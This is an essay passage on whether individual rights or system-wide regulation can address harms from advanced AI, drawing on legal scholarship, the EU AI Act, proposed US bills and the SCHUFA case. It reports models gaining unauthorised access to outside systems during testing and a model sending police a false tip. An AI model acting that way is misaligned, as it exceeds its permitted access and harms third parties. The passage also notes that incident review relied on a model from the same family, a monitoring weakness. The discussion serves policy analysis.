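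Long before AI agents were common, some scholars doubted that individuals could control automated systems. The American privacy scholar Daniel Solove gave three reasons in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* (2023). Many problems are systematic, so it is unreasonable to expect individuals to fix them. People lack the time and expertise to use their rights against every organisation that holds their data. People's data are also connected, so one person's choice affects others. Solove still sees rights as useful, but only as a small part of a larger structure.

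Advanced AI could weaken the second reason. A personal agent might send an access request after every refusal and compare the answers, which few people would do by hand. But chatbots already help people write complaints, and if regulators cannot keep up, the delay will move from the person to the regulator. Easier requests also would not help people who don't know that a model has harmed them, so Solove's other two reasons would remain.

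In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale feared that the search for a right to an explanation would distract from better remedies. In many of the cases that anger the public, they wrote, as quoted by Bygrave, a person wants the decision or action "simply not to have occurred". This is even more obviously true of the families suing OpenAI, who would gain little from an explanation of how a language model chooses its words. Edwards and Veale had more hope for measures such as impact assessments and certification, which can improve a system before it affects anyone.

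In *Binary Governance* (2019), Margot Kaminski argues that individual rights and system-wide regulation cannot replace each other. Kaminski separates three concerns about automated decisions. The first is errors and bias, which system-wide regulation is well suited to address. The other two are that the decision treats a person as an object and that nobody has justified its reasoning to them. Kaminski argues that only individual rights fully address these two. For example, a regulator can make a lender's software more accurate without anyone listening to the applicant.

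Kaminski also thinks that system-wide regulation needs outside pressure to work. Regulators often depend on companies for information and expertise, so they may come to see the problem as the companies do. People affected by a system can bring up failures that neither regulators nor companies were looking for. Kaminski and Urban later defended a right to contest AI decisions on similar grounds.

An individual right seems to add more when the affected person knows something that the overseer does not. A borrower who is refused a loan may know that the debt in her file belongs to her sister, and a parent may have the chat transcript that shows what went wrong. In the invented hiring example, by contrast, no rejected applicant knows anything useful that the employers could not find in their own records. Most people who live near a power station that a model might one day help someone attack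 also know nothing useful that the overseer does not, so their right to object would add very little to testing by experts with access to the model.

Kaminski's point about dignity is also strongest when somebody has made a decision about a person. A jobseeker deserves an answer about her application. If a runaway agent harms people by accident, they deserve compensation and an apology, but a chance to dispute its reasoning would be irrelevant.

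### Rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act imposes standing duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluations of a model, and restrict the model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

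None of this requires a harmed person to come forward. But a developer can report only what it has noticed, and the duty covers only serious incidents, such as a death or major property damage. A false tip that ends up as spam probably would not count.

Anthropic's search for past break-ins illustrates the first problem. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed that, by scanning about 141,000 test records, it had found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a fourth incident, from January, because the company had overlooked some tests with internet access. Anthropic came across those tests in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator.

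The company then searched about 481 million records. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million, roughly 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe or worse. People cannot read that many records, so detecting incidents depends on software, in this case a model from the same family as the ones under investigation. That may work well, but a weakness the models share could also affect the review.

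The owners of those systems learned about the break-ins from Anthropic. They could perhaps sue or go to the police, as with any intrusion. But laws against hacking usually require intent, and Anthropic had connected its models to the internet by mistake. The EU's AI Act might not have applied either, since it largely exempts research and testing before a model's release, and the January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers could dispute whether an accidental internet connection counts as that.

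In the United States, members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who has to notice a problem, and when:

- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The regulator would have to look at it even if nobody had complained.
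- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.
- Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would provide for evaluations but set no binding federal safety standards.

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act is the closest of these to an individual right. If an agent broke into someone's computer, the victim might no longer have to prove that the developer intended it. The victim would still need to know which developer's model was responsible, which the break-in might not reveal. The evaluators would help here too if they made the company disclose incidents it would otherwise keep secret.

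Approval in advance depends on the regulator having enough time and expertise. An understaffed AI regulator could end up approving models by default, as the CNIL usually did with public files in 1988. However, a handful of large developers would be easier to monitor.

Standing duties therefore also rely on people noticing and acting. But an evaluator, unlike a member of the public, has access to the model and is paid to look for problems. Evaluators can also miss things or face pressure to approve a product, which is a reason to let outsiders complain as well. Under the AI Act, companies that build on a general-purpose model have a right to complain about its developer, and a panel of scientists can send the Commission formal alerts, but a chatbot user who notices something alarming has a less direct route.

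### Where credit scores stop being a good guide

In the SCHUFA case, the same person, OQ, was scored, was denied the loan and held the right against automated decisions. With advanced AI, the person harmed can be someone other than the person who holds the right. In the First County Bank case, the son talked to the chatbot and his mother died. Stronger rights for the son over his own data would not have given his mother any rights.

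Credit scoring is also repetitive: SCHUFA applied a similar method to millions of people, so a ruling on one score could change how credit agencies across Europe work. A general-purpose model, by contrast, might write a letter for one user and search a network for another. Djeffal compares AI to the printing press and the steam engine because any assessment of it depends on how people use it. A ruling that a model handled one task badly may therefore have little relevance to its other tasks.

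Developers also replace their models faster than courts decide cases. OQ complained in 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and ChatGPT had been available for a year by the time the CJEU ruled. A ruling on a general principle can outlast a model, as the one on scoring probably will, but a court may order a developer to correct a particular fault only after the developer has withdrawn the faulty model.

A right to contest the reasons for a decision also assumes that somebody had reasons and can revise them. SCHUFA's software did what SCHUFA wanted, and if a court orders a lender to stop using a criterion such as age, the lender knows how to comply. But nobody at Anthropic had chosen to send the police a false tip, so the company had no policy to defend or drop. It could change the training and test the result, but it could not just delete a rule.

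Finally, lenders tend to repeat the same kinds of mistakes, and each mistake usually does limited harm. Courts can wait for someone like OQ to bring a case, take five years to decide it, and still help later applicants. Other people are refused in the meantime, but most of them survive it. If a model helps someone shut down a hospital, a ruling five years later might protect other hospitals, but it would not help the patients who were there that day.
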